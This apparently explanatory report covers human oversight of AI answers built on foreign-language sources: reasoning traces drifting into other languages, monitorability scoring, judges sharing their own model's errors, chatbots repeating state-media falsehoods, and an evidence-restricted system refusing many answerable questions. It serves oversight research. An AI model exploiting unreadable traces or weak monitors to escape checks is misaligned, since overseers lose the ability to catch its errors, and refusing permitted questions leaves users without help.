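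The researchers reduced the drift by lowering the probability of words in other languages as the model writes. Drift towards English suits the analyst, who asks in English, but a Russian-speaking colleague with English sources could get an answer they can't read.

### Traces in another language

Reasoning traces can drift out of the user's language because developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever language the trace is in. Requiring the user's language can reduce accuracy, as Qi and colleagues found on competition mathematics.

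A developer has to measure how readable reasoning traces are to notice when they become unreadable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace entirely in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility, the same as gibberish, and a mixture of languages gets 2. In one example, a model answers an English question about a triangle with complete reasoning in German, and gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

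The researchers base the rule on the assumption that the first person to monitor a trace is the user who wrote the prompt. They also want a monitor to flag any unexpected language switch. They acknowledge that the rule may be wrong for tasks that benefit from another language, such as translation, or for models that reason mainly in a language other than the user's. A later version of the rule might accept any widely used language.

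These reservations matter for reports on foreign news. A model that quotes the key Russian sentence in its trace and then explains it in English gives a bilingual reader something to check, but it could lose points for mixing languages. If it writes only "The story states that the ministry confirmed the resumption", the trace is legible to the analyst but doesn't show the misreading, so legibility doesn't measure whether the reasoning is right. The researchers also score only traces that led to a correct answer, to keep a model's confusion on hard problems from affecting the measure. The scores therefore don't show how readable traces are when the model gets the answer wrong, which is when an overseer would most want to read them.

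Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, averaged at least 97 percent of the maximum legibility score. The test questions were nearly all in English, so the result provides little evidence about legibility when users write in Japanese or Thai. R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, presumably for only part of a trace, since no trace scored below 2.

A developer can also have a second model monitor the traces for signs of misbehaviour. Such a monitor can probably read a Chinese trace far better than an auditor who knows only English. Emmons and colleagues leave monitoring in other languages to future work, and there seems to be little direct evidence on how well it works. The results for judges suggest that a strong monitor would do almost as well in Chinese as in English, but worse in languages such as Yoruba. They don't show how well it would follow a trace that changes language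 halfway through.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Replacing the bilingual reader with a model creates a circularity if one family of models translates the story, writes the answer and judges the result. The chance that an error gets through is

P(error passes) = P(writer is wrong) × P(judge accepts, given that the writer is wrong)

Suppose a model writing an answer reverses the meaning of 20 sentences in 1,000. A judge that catches 90 percent of these errors misses 2. If the judge is the same model and misreads most of the same sentences, it might catch only 30 percent and miss 14. Both judges could score equally well on a validation test built from other systems' mistakes, so the developer would not see the difference.

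This risk is greater for languages that few models cover, according to the review of 33 papers. Judges tend to overrate text from their own model, and a developer working in such a language may have hardly any other models to use as a judge.

It is hard to tell in a given case whether a judge favours its own work. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, by Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote advice on matters such as finance, and six models, including GPT-4o mini itself, judged it in six languages. GPT-4o mini gave all the advice the same safety verdict in every language, evidently that it was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice. But the other four judges also tended to approve it, so GPT-4o mini may have had a looser standard rather than a bias towards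 its own work. Its consistency across languages doesn't show that it judged well, since any judge that always gives the same verdict is consistent.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored the traces with Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked for favouritism by scoring them again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results were similar. With Flash, the legibility scores of the two Gemini models hardly changed, while that of the Chinese model Qwen3 fell from 97.3 to 93.6 percent. The lower score may be fair, but both scorers come from Google, and testing for a bias they share would have required a scorer from another developer.

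One reply to the circularity argument is that a judge can be useful without being fully independent. Answering a narrow question about one sentence is a simpler task than condensing a whole story, so even the same model may catch its own mistakes. A different or stronger judge should catch more. When Liu, Fan and Fu passed the least confident tenth of Jev's exam verdicts to GPT-6.1, accuracy rose from 89.6 to 92.7 percent, compared with 90.2 percent when they passed on a random tenth. But the same procedure brought no gain when the task was to choose the better of two responses, and the researchers cite another study in which such routing helped little because the judges shared many errors.

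Jev's confidence could also help decide what a person needs to read. When its confidence in a verdict on an exam answer was at least 95 percent, the verdict was right 99.2 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of its verdicts reached that level.

Several judges can also vote. When Fu and Liu took the majority verdict of three open models, it was more consistent across languages than the least consistent model in eight of ten comparisons, but more consistent than the most consistent model in only two. Voting therefore protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is good, but a developer with some bilingual test data could often do better by using it to pick one judge. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) instead combines a single judge's assessments of the same item in several languages, and reports gains in accuracy and consistency. Voting over repeated runs in one language did about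 as well as a single run.

The analyst could try this by having a judge assess her sentence in English, Russian and Chinese. She would have to supply the original Russian story each time, because a translation might have dropped the *не*.

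## Cases from hospitals, evidence reviews, encyclopedias and news

Doctors, medical researchers, encyclopedia editors and journalists relied on text they couldn't read long before they could ask a model to judge it. Their experience shows what happens when people do this with real documents. Most of these cases involve only translation or only search, so each covers just part of the analyst's problem.

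### Discharge instructions

Patients leaving an American emergency department usually get written instructions, part of which the doctor types specifically for them. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) collected 100 of these individualized texts, deliberately including many with medication changes, and used Google Translate to put them into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English. Clinicians then judged whether each of the 647 sentences had kept its content and how much harm any error might do.

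Google Translate translated 92 percent of the sentences correctly into Spanish and 81 percent into Chinese. The clinicians saw potential for significant harm in 15 Spanish sentences (2 percent) and 50 Chinese ones (8 percent). Each patient's instructions averaged six or seven sentences, so if the harmful errors had fallen at random, about 14 percent of the Spanish sets and 41 percent of the Chinese sets would have contained at least one. The real shares were probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in badly written instructions.

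One doctor told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient had talked to a kidney specialist. In hospital English, "hold" means to stop taking it. The translation program turned this into an instruction to keep taking the medicine in Chinese, and to keep the medicine in Spanish. The clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening. Other errors began with typos. When a doctor typed "You have a low back stain" instead of "strain", the Chinese translation described a spot on the lower back. An English reader would easily correct the typo, but the program translated it literally. Spelling and grammar mistakes multiplied the odds of a wrong translation by about 2.6 in both languages.

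These are outgoing translations for the doctor but incoming translations for the patient, who is in much the same position as the insurance analyst. "Keep taking the medicine" is an ordinary instruction, and nothing in the Chinese sentence would make a patient doubt it. The error rates are out of date, because they describe Google Translate as it was before 2019, and Khoong and colleagues had no human translations for comparison. They also rated the effects each error could have, but did not follow any patients.

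Later tests found fewer errors. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 and added Russian to the languages tested. Both tools translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. *Beyond translation* (2026), a review of AI interpreting in health care, gives their Russian results as about 89 percent for ChatGPT-4 and 80 percent for Google Translate, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6 percent of instruction sets. Because the 6 percent figure counts whole sets, it is comparable to the rough estimates of 14 and 41 percent above, not to the 2 and 8 percent.

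Machine translation has been less accurate in less common languages. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021) tested 20 common phrases in seven languages, with accuracy ranging from 94 percent in Spanish to 55 percent in Armenian, according to Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. Wu and colleagues had professional medical translators rate Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese versions of four sets of instructions. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The translators found potentially harmful errors in the Albanian and Portuguese texts from Copilot and Google Translate, but none in ChatGPT-4's.

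Each tool produced only 12 translations. A tool that made no harmful error in 12 could still make one in up to 22 percent of instruction sets, at the usual 95 percent confidence. The researchers used the tools as they were in September 2024, and current models are probably better.

Doctors depend on incoming translation when a patient speaks or brings records from abroad, but there is much less evidence about it. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, cites systematic reviews in which tools were substantially less accurate when translating into English than out of it, particularly from non-European languages. In Lopez Vera's hypothetical example, a patient's idiom for chest pressure is translated as "discomfort", so the doctor puts off further tests. By contrast, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk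 for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026) covers 20 real outpatient consultations with 2,450 exchanges between physicians and patients. ChatGPT's median scores for accuracy and satisfaction were the highest possible, well above those of the other two tools, though a high median doesn't rule out a few dangerous mistakes.

### The US rule on human review

For American health care, the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule was still in the code on 20 July 2026. It binds "covered entities", which include hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money.

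The Department of Health and Human Services based the rule on its reading of the research. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* quotes it as finding error rates in all studies "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". The newer results for Spanish and Chinese weaken that argument somewhat, but the results for Russian and Armenian show why a regulator might not want to rely on an average.

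*AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026), a lawyer's account of the rules, reports that in May 2024 the department declined to require human review of every machine translation or to make providers tell patients when they had used one. In a letter that December, the department allowed an exception for emergencies. A hospital may hand over an unreviewed translation if waiting isn't feasible, but a translator must check it as soon as practicable, and the hospital should warn the patient that it may contain errors. As of May 2026, a bill before the California Senate would go further and exclude AI without human review from the state's definition of "translation".

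Most emergency instructions are technical, and accuracy matters in nearly all of them, so hospitals that follow the rule can rarely do without a translator. Many hospitals have none available. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Strictly requiring review can therefore leave patients with English instructions they can't read, which may be worse than a translation that is right nine times out of ten.

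The rule's wording covers translation in both directions. It could plausibly apply when an American doctor uses machine translation to read a patient's Russian hospital records, since the patient's care depends on them. It is unlikely to apply when a doctor asks a chatbot a general question and the chatbot answers from Russian medical journals, because the section concerns patients' access to care, not doctors' reference material.

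### Clinical trials the reviewers cannot read

Medical researchers face the analyst's task more directly when they write a systematic review, which gathers all the trials of a treatment and combines their results. Many leave out trials in other languages because translation is expensive. Others machine-translate the trial reports and copy the data from the English output. Researchers have compared data copied from these incoming translations with what native readers take from the originals.

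Balk, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports*, used ten trials in each of five languages. For each trial, two fluent readers extracted data from the original report, and two researchers who did not know the language extracted the same items from a Google translation. The table shows how many items the second group usually got right and how many they almost always got right.

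| Language | Items correct more than half the time | Items correct more than 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 93% | 30% |
| German | 89% | 22% |
| Japanese | 89% | 19% |
| French | 85% | 26% |
| Chinese | 78% | 41% |

Chinese ranks both first and last because the researchers did very well on some items and very poorly on others. In every language they did better on a trial's design than on its results, which a review needs most. In every language except Spanish, they were significantly more likely to make mistakes about outcomes and results than when they read English trials.

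The researchers, who were experienced at reading studies, also rated their confidence in each translation, but the ratings were almost no help in telling which of their extractions to trust. Overall accuracy was between 76 and 79 percent at every level of confidence. With Chinese trials, they were right 88 percent of the time when they had little confidence and 73 percent when they had more, though with only ten trials per language this reversal may be chance. French was the exception, with 94 percent accuracy at strong confidence and 67 percent below that.

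Google replaced its translation method soon afterwards. Jackson, Kuriyama and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The Accuracy of Google Translate for Abstracting Data From Non-English-Language Trials* (2019), using 45 trials in nine languages, including Russian and Chinese. One researcher who knew none of the languages extracted data from the translations, and native-speaking physicians extracted data from the originals. They agreed on 91 percent of 6,370 items, according to Healio's *Google Translate accurately translates clinical trial data* (2019), and agreement ranged from 85 to 97 percent across languages.

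That leaves disagreements on about 13 of roughly 142 items per trial. In an interview published as *Google Translate Does a Good Job Abstracting Data From Non-English Trials* (2019), Jackson attributed the differences to human error rather than translation. This is quite believable, since people also make many mistakes when they extract data from English trials. Balk and colleagues cite checks of published reviews that found discrepancies with the original papers in a quarter to two thirds of cases. If Jackson is right, a bilingual reader would have removed few of the disagreements.

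Evidence reviewers often don't make clear how they handled studies in other languages. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 2,271 reviews. About a quarter included translated studies, mostly with the help of human translators, and 93 reported electronic translation. In 64 percent of the reviews, readers couldn't tell whether the team had translated anything. Plans for future reviews rely more on machine translation. Of the 97 protocols in *Language inclusion intentions in scoping reviews* (2025) that explained how the team would read foreign-language studies, 30 mentioned machine translation and 11 mentioned a hired translator.

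*Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke* (2025) describes a sensible compromise. The team used Google Translate on parts of some Chinese trials, and a Chinese-speaking colleague checked a random tenth of the extracted data and found no serious errors. A check like this would probably expose an error that recurs throughout the data, but it is much less likely to catch a rare one, since a single reversed result has a 90 percent chance of falling outside the sample.

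Nobody seems to have repeated these comparisons with a current language model, and *From Living Systematic Reviews to Fully AI-Driven Reviews* (2026) still lists the translation of foreign literature as needing further validation. The results are encouraging for the analyst, but her task is harder in some ways. The reviewers were looking for specific items on a form, and they had the whole article in translation, with its tables and, in Balk and colleagues' study, any English abstract the journal printed. The analyst gets one sentence that a model has already chosen and condensed.

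### The silver mine of Kashin

Sources can be deliberately false as well as accidentally mistranslated. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes one of the largest hoaxes in Wikipedia's history, the work of a Chinese Wikipedia contributor called Zhemao. A fantasy novelist who goes by Yifan was looking for ideas and came across an article on the great silver mine of Kashin. According to the article, 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had worked there, and Moscow and the principality of Tver had fought over the mine from 1305 to 1485. Hundreds of related articles described the battles, the nobles and the engineers.

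Yifan tried to read further and became suspicious. The Russian Wikipedia articles on the same events were shorter than the Chinese ones or did not exist, which was odd for events in Russian history. The footnote to a passage about medieval mining led to an academic paper on automated mining in the 21st century. The Kashin mine had never existed, though Kashin is a real town.

Wikipedia's investigators found that Zhemao had been falsifying Chinese and Russian history since 2010, using at least four accounts to vouch for one another. She had created 206 articles and added to hundreds more, writing several million words in all. On her profile, she claimed to have a degree in Russian history and a Russian husband. She wrote in her apology that she was a housewife with a high-school education, and that she had invented most of the articles to fill gaps left by her first few edits. Editors deleted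 most of the articles and undid her changes to others, but warned that some of the false history might have spread to other sites.

English Wikipedia's verifiability policy lets editors cite sources in any language, but they should prefer English ones of equal quality. An editor who doubts a citation can ask for a quotation from the original, and anyone who quotes a foreign-language text should add an English translation. Editors should prefer published translations to those by Wikipedia's editors, and either to machine translation, which they should not rely on in contentious articles or biographies of living people. Each language edition sets its own rules, so these did not govern Zhemao's articles. Even if they had, they would have helped only after somebody doubted a citation, and for years hardly anyone did because her articles were dull.

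Zhemao deceived people deliberately, and her case is not evidence of how often AI systems invent facts or sources. It does show which checks work on a false but self-consistent account. Reading more of her articles would have made the mine seem more real, just as asking one model the same question again can make a wrong answer seem more certain. Yifan made progress by consulting text that Zhemao had not written, and neither clue required much knowledge of the subject. An overseer can often do the same by translating the title of a cited document. This would reveal that a paper is about the wrong century, but not that the AI's answer left out a "not" from the source.

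Sixth Tone's reporters themselves wrongly assumed that the town was as fictional as the mine, and printed its name in a Chinese spelling, "Kashen". They found the error by reading an article from the Russian-language site Meduza through Google Translate. The translated article could reveal the error because someone else had written it independently.

### NewsGuard's audit in seven languages

Chatbots that search the web combine both problems, because they may draw on false sources in a language the user can't read. The most widely quoted figures come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In the original report, *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on false claims in the news. They counted a response as a failure if it repeated the false claim or did not answer.

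According to The Day After AI's *AI's Misinformation Crisis*, the audit used 30 prompts and produced 2,100 responses, or 300 per language. The failure rate was 55 percent in Russian, 51.33 in Chinese, 48 in Spanish, 43.33 in German, 43 in English, 38.67 in Italian and 34.33 in French.

NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) attributes the pattern to the sources available in each language. Where state media dominate and independent outlets are few, chatbots repeat what they find most often. That is reasonable for Russian and Chinese, but it doesn't explain why Spanish did worse than English or why French did best.

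The figures are hard to interpret because NewsGuard counts non-responses as failures, although a chatbot that declines to answer does not mislead anybody. NewsGuard's audit from a month earlier, *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), found a failure rate of 62 percent, of which non-responses made up 21.67 points. The audit before that found 44.33 percent. The rate can thus change by 18 points between audits, more than the 12-point difference between Russian and English. Comparisons within one audit are safer, but they still depend heavily on which false claims NewsGuard picks.

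NewsGuard chooses prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so its 55 percent figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary questions in Russian get wrong answers. The claims come from its private database. NewsGuard licenses its data to AI companies as a remedy for the faults it measures, which gives it a commercial interest in the result.

In a newer audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) count false answers separately from refusals. They asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims favourable to China, first neutrally and then as a user who already believed the claim. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24 percent of English answers and 33 percent of Mandarin ones, though ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi repeated them more often in English. Each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language, so NewsGuard's finding that Meta's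 was 2.5 times more likely to repeat a claim in Mandarin is based on five answers in Mandarin and two in English.

In an audit, Mistral's chatbot was asked in English and in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. It answered in English that there was no credible evidence of this, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Across the audit, Chinese-language pages from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, and no Sputnik pages appeared in the English ones.

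Asking in English may not protect the analyst. These audits varied the language of the question, but her system searches Russian, Chinese and Arabic news whatever language she uses. It may therefore give her the same material that a Mandarin speaker would get, translated into English. A site in English can also have ties to foreign state media. For the petition, Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, an English-language site that the French government's agency against foreign interference has traced to employees of Chinese state media.

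### Russian state sources in Western languages

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, studied which sources chatbots cite. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18 percent cited Russian state media, sites tied to Russian intelligence or sites known from Russian influence operations. The share was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for slanted ones and 24 percent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

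The language of the question made little difference. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. NewsGuard, by contrast, found a large gap between Spanish and French, although the two studies measured different things. Maristany de las Casas asked no questions in Russian or Chinese, the languages in which NewsGuard found the highest failure rates. A citation is not always a fault, because a chatbot may cite a state outlet to report what a government claims.

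An overseer will not always recognise state media from the web address. Asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT answered with an English article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which it had found on an Azerbaijani site. A reader of English could check whether the article supported the claim, and it may well have done so. But a bilingual assessor who checked only that would pass the sentence even if the source was dishonest.

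### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a general duty of human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in employment, credit assessment or law enforcement. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

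These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Article 14 does not mention language. Suppose an asylum office uses AI to assess evidence in Arabic, and the caseworker who must approve each assessment reads only German. A lawyer could argue that the caseworker can't "correctly interpret" an output without some access to the Arabic, or that the office has appointed someone who lacks the necessary competence. The office could reply that the output is in German and that the caseworker understands it. The US health rule leaves less room for this dispute because it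 specifies a qualified translator.

The Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task, and a system that does only preparatory work can fall outside the high-risk class even in a sensitive field. Article 14 might therefore not apply to a translation tool in the asylum office, although if the tool dropped a "not", the error would still reach the caseworker. Article 14 probably would not apply to the analyst's system either, since the Act's list of high-risk uses covers life and health insurance but not cargo insurance.

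## Ways to make foreign-language evidence checkable

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to interpret a system's output, but it lets the provider decide how to make that possible. The analyst with the grain terminal report has an English sentence and a link to a Russian story. A provider could show her more of the evidence or a second system's interpretation of it, and her employer could pay a bilingual reader to check part of it.

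### An evidence record for each claim

The easiest change is to replace the bare link with an evidence record, a short entry that holds what a checker needs to check one claim. The record for the sentence about the ministry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On Tuesday the ministry confirmed that the terminal had resumed loading. |
| Exact passage | Во вторник министерство не подтвердило, что терминал возобновил погрузку. |
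| Close translation | On Tuesday the ministry did not confirm that the terminal had resumed loading. |
| Word by word | on Tuesday / ministry / not / confirmed / that / terminal / resumed / loading |
| Language, publisher, date | Russian, a regional newspaper, Wednesday |
| Disputed term | *погрузка* can mean loading ships or loading railway wagons |

Here the analyst can see that the claim contradicts the close translation. She would see no contradiction if the system had dropped the *не* ("not") from both the claim and the translation, or had copied the claim into the translation field. The word-by-word line offers some protection, because a program can build it from an ordinary dictionary without a language model. But it can also mislead her, because Russian often uses two negatives where English uses one, so "Никто не подтвердил" ("Nobody confirmed") becomes "nobody not confirmed".

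The exact passage is useful to the overseer even though she can't read it. A simple program can check that the passage occurs in the cited story, which rules out an invented quotation. A Russian speaker can compare one sentence with the claim in a minute or so, instead of searching the article for the passage the answer relied on. The record does not reveal a passage taken out of context, a dishonest publisher, or a correction that the system never retrieved.

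Tests with people support several parts of this design. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) compared answers that quote their sources word for word with increasingly free paraphrases. People found the freer answers more useful but took up to three times as long to verify them, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. The sources were in English. The analyst's claims can't be word-for-word quotations, but they can stay close to a translation of one passage instead of condensing a whole article.

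In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a full document, a few retrieved passages, or a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They were also fast with the explanations, but relied on them too much and made more mistakes. Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants had up to five minutes per claim to accept an AI verdict or decide to do more research. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they used the evidence throughout, but less often when they also had an explanation. Many tried to judge the sources' reliability even though the researchers had hidden the source names, which is a good reason to include the publisher in the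 record.

The publisher's name may not be enough if a newspaper is only repeating a news agency. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that readers can expand in steps, from the claim to an excerpt and then to the sources the excerpt cites. With comparable effort, participants who used these citations revised AI-generated claims better than participants who chatted with a model about the papers. But a record of sources can reassure people who never read it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites a study in which just showing sources made people more confident in AI answers.

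The test closest to the analyst's position dates from 2009. In *Correcting Automatic Translations through Collaborations between MT and Monolingual Target-Language Users*, Albrecht, Hwa and Marai asked eight people who did not speak Chinese to correct English machine translations of four short Chinese passages. For two of the passages, they could see dictionary meanings for each word, lines linking the English words to the Chinese ones, alternative translations and similar sentences. One translation began quite fluently with "Two years ago this month", but the lines crossed in a way that suggested the system had wrongly separated "two" from "months".

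Bilingual judges scored the original machine translations at 0.35 on average, corrections made without the aids at 0.42, corrections made with them at 0.53, and a bilingual speaker's translation at 0.83. Corrections made with the aids closed a little more than a third of the gap between the machine translations and the bilingual speaker's. The aids helped most with an article about Michael Jordan's knee, where two participants who knew basketball did about as well as the bilingual speaker. An analyst who knows ports might have a similar advantage. But participants took 6.3 minutes per sentence with the aids and 2.5 without, so correcting eight sentences with the aids would take about 50 minutes. Current machine translations are much better, and their remaining errors may be harder to repair this way.

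### Answers limited to retrieved evidence

A system can complete such a record only if it has a passage to put in it, and it should decline to answer when it has none. *MTRACE* (Bakkali and Mudet, 2026) describes a system like this for French and English Wikipedia. The system retrieves ten extracts and is instructed not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions. If the extracts don't contain the answer, it must say that it can't answer from the information provided.

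The system refused to answer all 10 questions that had no answer, such as how the Romans' interstellar travels influenced Egyptian temples. It also refused 18 of the 40 answerable questions, often broad ones such as the consequences of the First World War in Europe. An overseer would see a refusal instead of an unsupported answer, but she might have to research many of the refused questions herself.

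The instructions did not guarantee that the answers were faithful either. An automatic judge measured the share of each answer's claims that the extracts supported, and the average over all 50 questions was 0.354. Refusals lower this average, but even if every refusal of an answerable question scored zero, the 22 actual answers averaged at most about 0.76. The system also answered an English question about the American Civil War in French, although its instructions were to answer in the language of the question. It runs on a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a current model would probably follow the instructions better.

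When a system abstains, the overseer also can't tell whether the evidence exists and the system failed to find it. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested research agents on documents that the researchers had translated out of English. The agents' citations became less complete and less accurate. When the agents were given every document they needed, their accuracy rose by roughly 65 to 75 percentage points, so most of their failures came from the search. Their accuracy was still lower than with the original documents. If the analyst's system refuses a question, she should try a new search, with the terminal's name in Russian, before she concludes that nobody has reported on it.

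### Comparing independent translations

With two translations of the Russian story in front of her, the analyst can spot a "not" that appears in only one. Martindale and Carpuat's intelligence analysts judged relevance better with a second translation. The benefit depends on how often both systems make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claim, and it applies equally to two systems that translate the same sentence:

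P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if two equally accurate systems always fail on the same sentences.

Suppose two translation systems each reverse the meaning of 50 in 1,000 negated sentences (an invented rate). If their errors are independent, both systems fail on only 2.5 sentences on average, so comparing their translations exposes 47 or 48 of the first system's 50 errors. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.7, both fail on about 36 sentences, and the comparison exposes only about 14 of the 50. The correlated pair would also look better to the analyst, because its translations would disagree on about 29 sentences instead of 95.

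Real correlations may be lower than 0.7. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on simple true-or-false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their text answers. At that level, the comparison in the example would miss about 14 of the 50 errors, nearly six times as many as the analyst would expect from independent systems, but it would still be well worth making. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for negations lost in translation.

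Comparing translations from two systems exposes an error only if the translations differ. The systems may mistranslate a port's technical term in different ways, which would alert the analyst. But if both drop a "not", their translations will probably have the same wrong meaning. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered an exam question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

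Choosing a second translation system from a different developer is sensible but gives only limited protection. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts on claims from their internal activations, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models still accepted 8.9 percent of false claims in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8 percent in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs (8.9 against 8.4 percent). The second system's accuracy probably matters more than who developed it.

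Adding more systems and taking a majority vote can make the answers less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. This suggests that when one translation differs from the rest, the analyst has reason to ask a Russian speaker rather than accept the majority version.

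She can also ask a model separately whether the story supports the claim that the ministry confirmed the resumption and whether it supports the claim that the ministry did not. If the model says yes to both, she knows without reading Russian that at least one answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models' text answers had both accepted. It missed the rest because the errors were consistent. For example, a model that overlooks *не* ("not") would accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it would pass the check.

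*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* tested whether comparing translations by different models can help find errors. Three models each translated 15,493 passages from Pali into English, and a program measured how much each translation differed from the other two. Reviewing the 20 percent of translations that differed most would catch an estimated 41 percent of major errors, twice as many as reviewing a random 20 percent. When the selection also took into account how rare a passage's wording was, the estimate rose to 61 percent.

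The study also translated the English back into Pali and used a program to compare the result with the original, a comparison that a reader without Pali could not have made. This caught real errors, but the combined measure had already caught most of them.

Scores from three stronger models worked best. In a sample with extra high-risk passages, reviewing the worst-scored fifth caught 95 percent of the major errors. But the same three models had also labelled the errors, though with a human translation to refer to. When the study's author, who reads Pali, labelled 500 translations from the same sample, the worst-scored fifth of these contained 74 percent of the errors the author considered major. The 500 were chosen to be difficult, which may explain part of the drop.

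### Sampled bilingual audits

A bilingual reader can check some citations from a large collection, and their findings indicate how far to trust the rest. If a share q of the citations is bad and the reader checks n chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad citation is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the citations are bad, a random sample of 59 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one bad citation. Someone who can read the sources checks the sample and gives the overseer a list of verdicts. At one to five minutes per check, this takes about one to five hours, whether the collection holds 1,000 citations or a million.

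The formula assumes that the reader recognises every bad citation. If they recognise four in five, the chance of finding at least one falls to 91 percent, and it takes 74 checks to bring it back to 95 percent. Even if all 59 citations checked are good, a collection of 1,000 could still contain nearly 50 bad ones.

Random sampling is poor at finding rare errors, however grave they are. If only two of 1,000 citations reverse a fact on which somebody will risk money, a random sample of 59 has about an 11 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can improve the odds by first sorting the citations by risk. Suppose 50 of them support a decision and contain a negation, a sum of money or a deadline. If the auditor checks 40 of these and 19 of the other 950, the chance of finding at least one grave error rises to 96 percent if both are among the 50, and to about 80 percent if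 only one is.

The auditor then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Each check in the risky group stands for 1.25 citations, and each check in the other group stands for 50. If the reader finds one error in each group, the raw rate is 2 in 59, or 3.4 percent, but the estimate for the whole collection is about 51 errors in 1,000, or 5.1 percent. This estimate is rough because nearly all of it comes from the one error in the second group.

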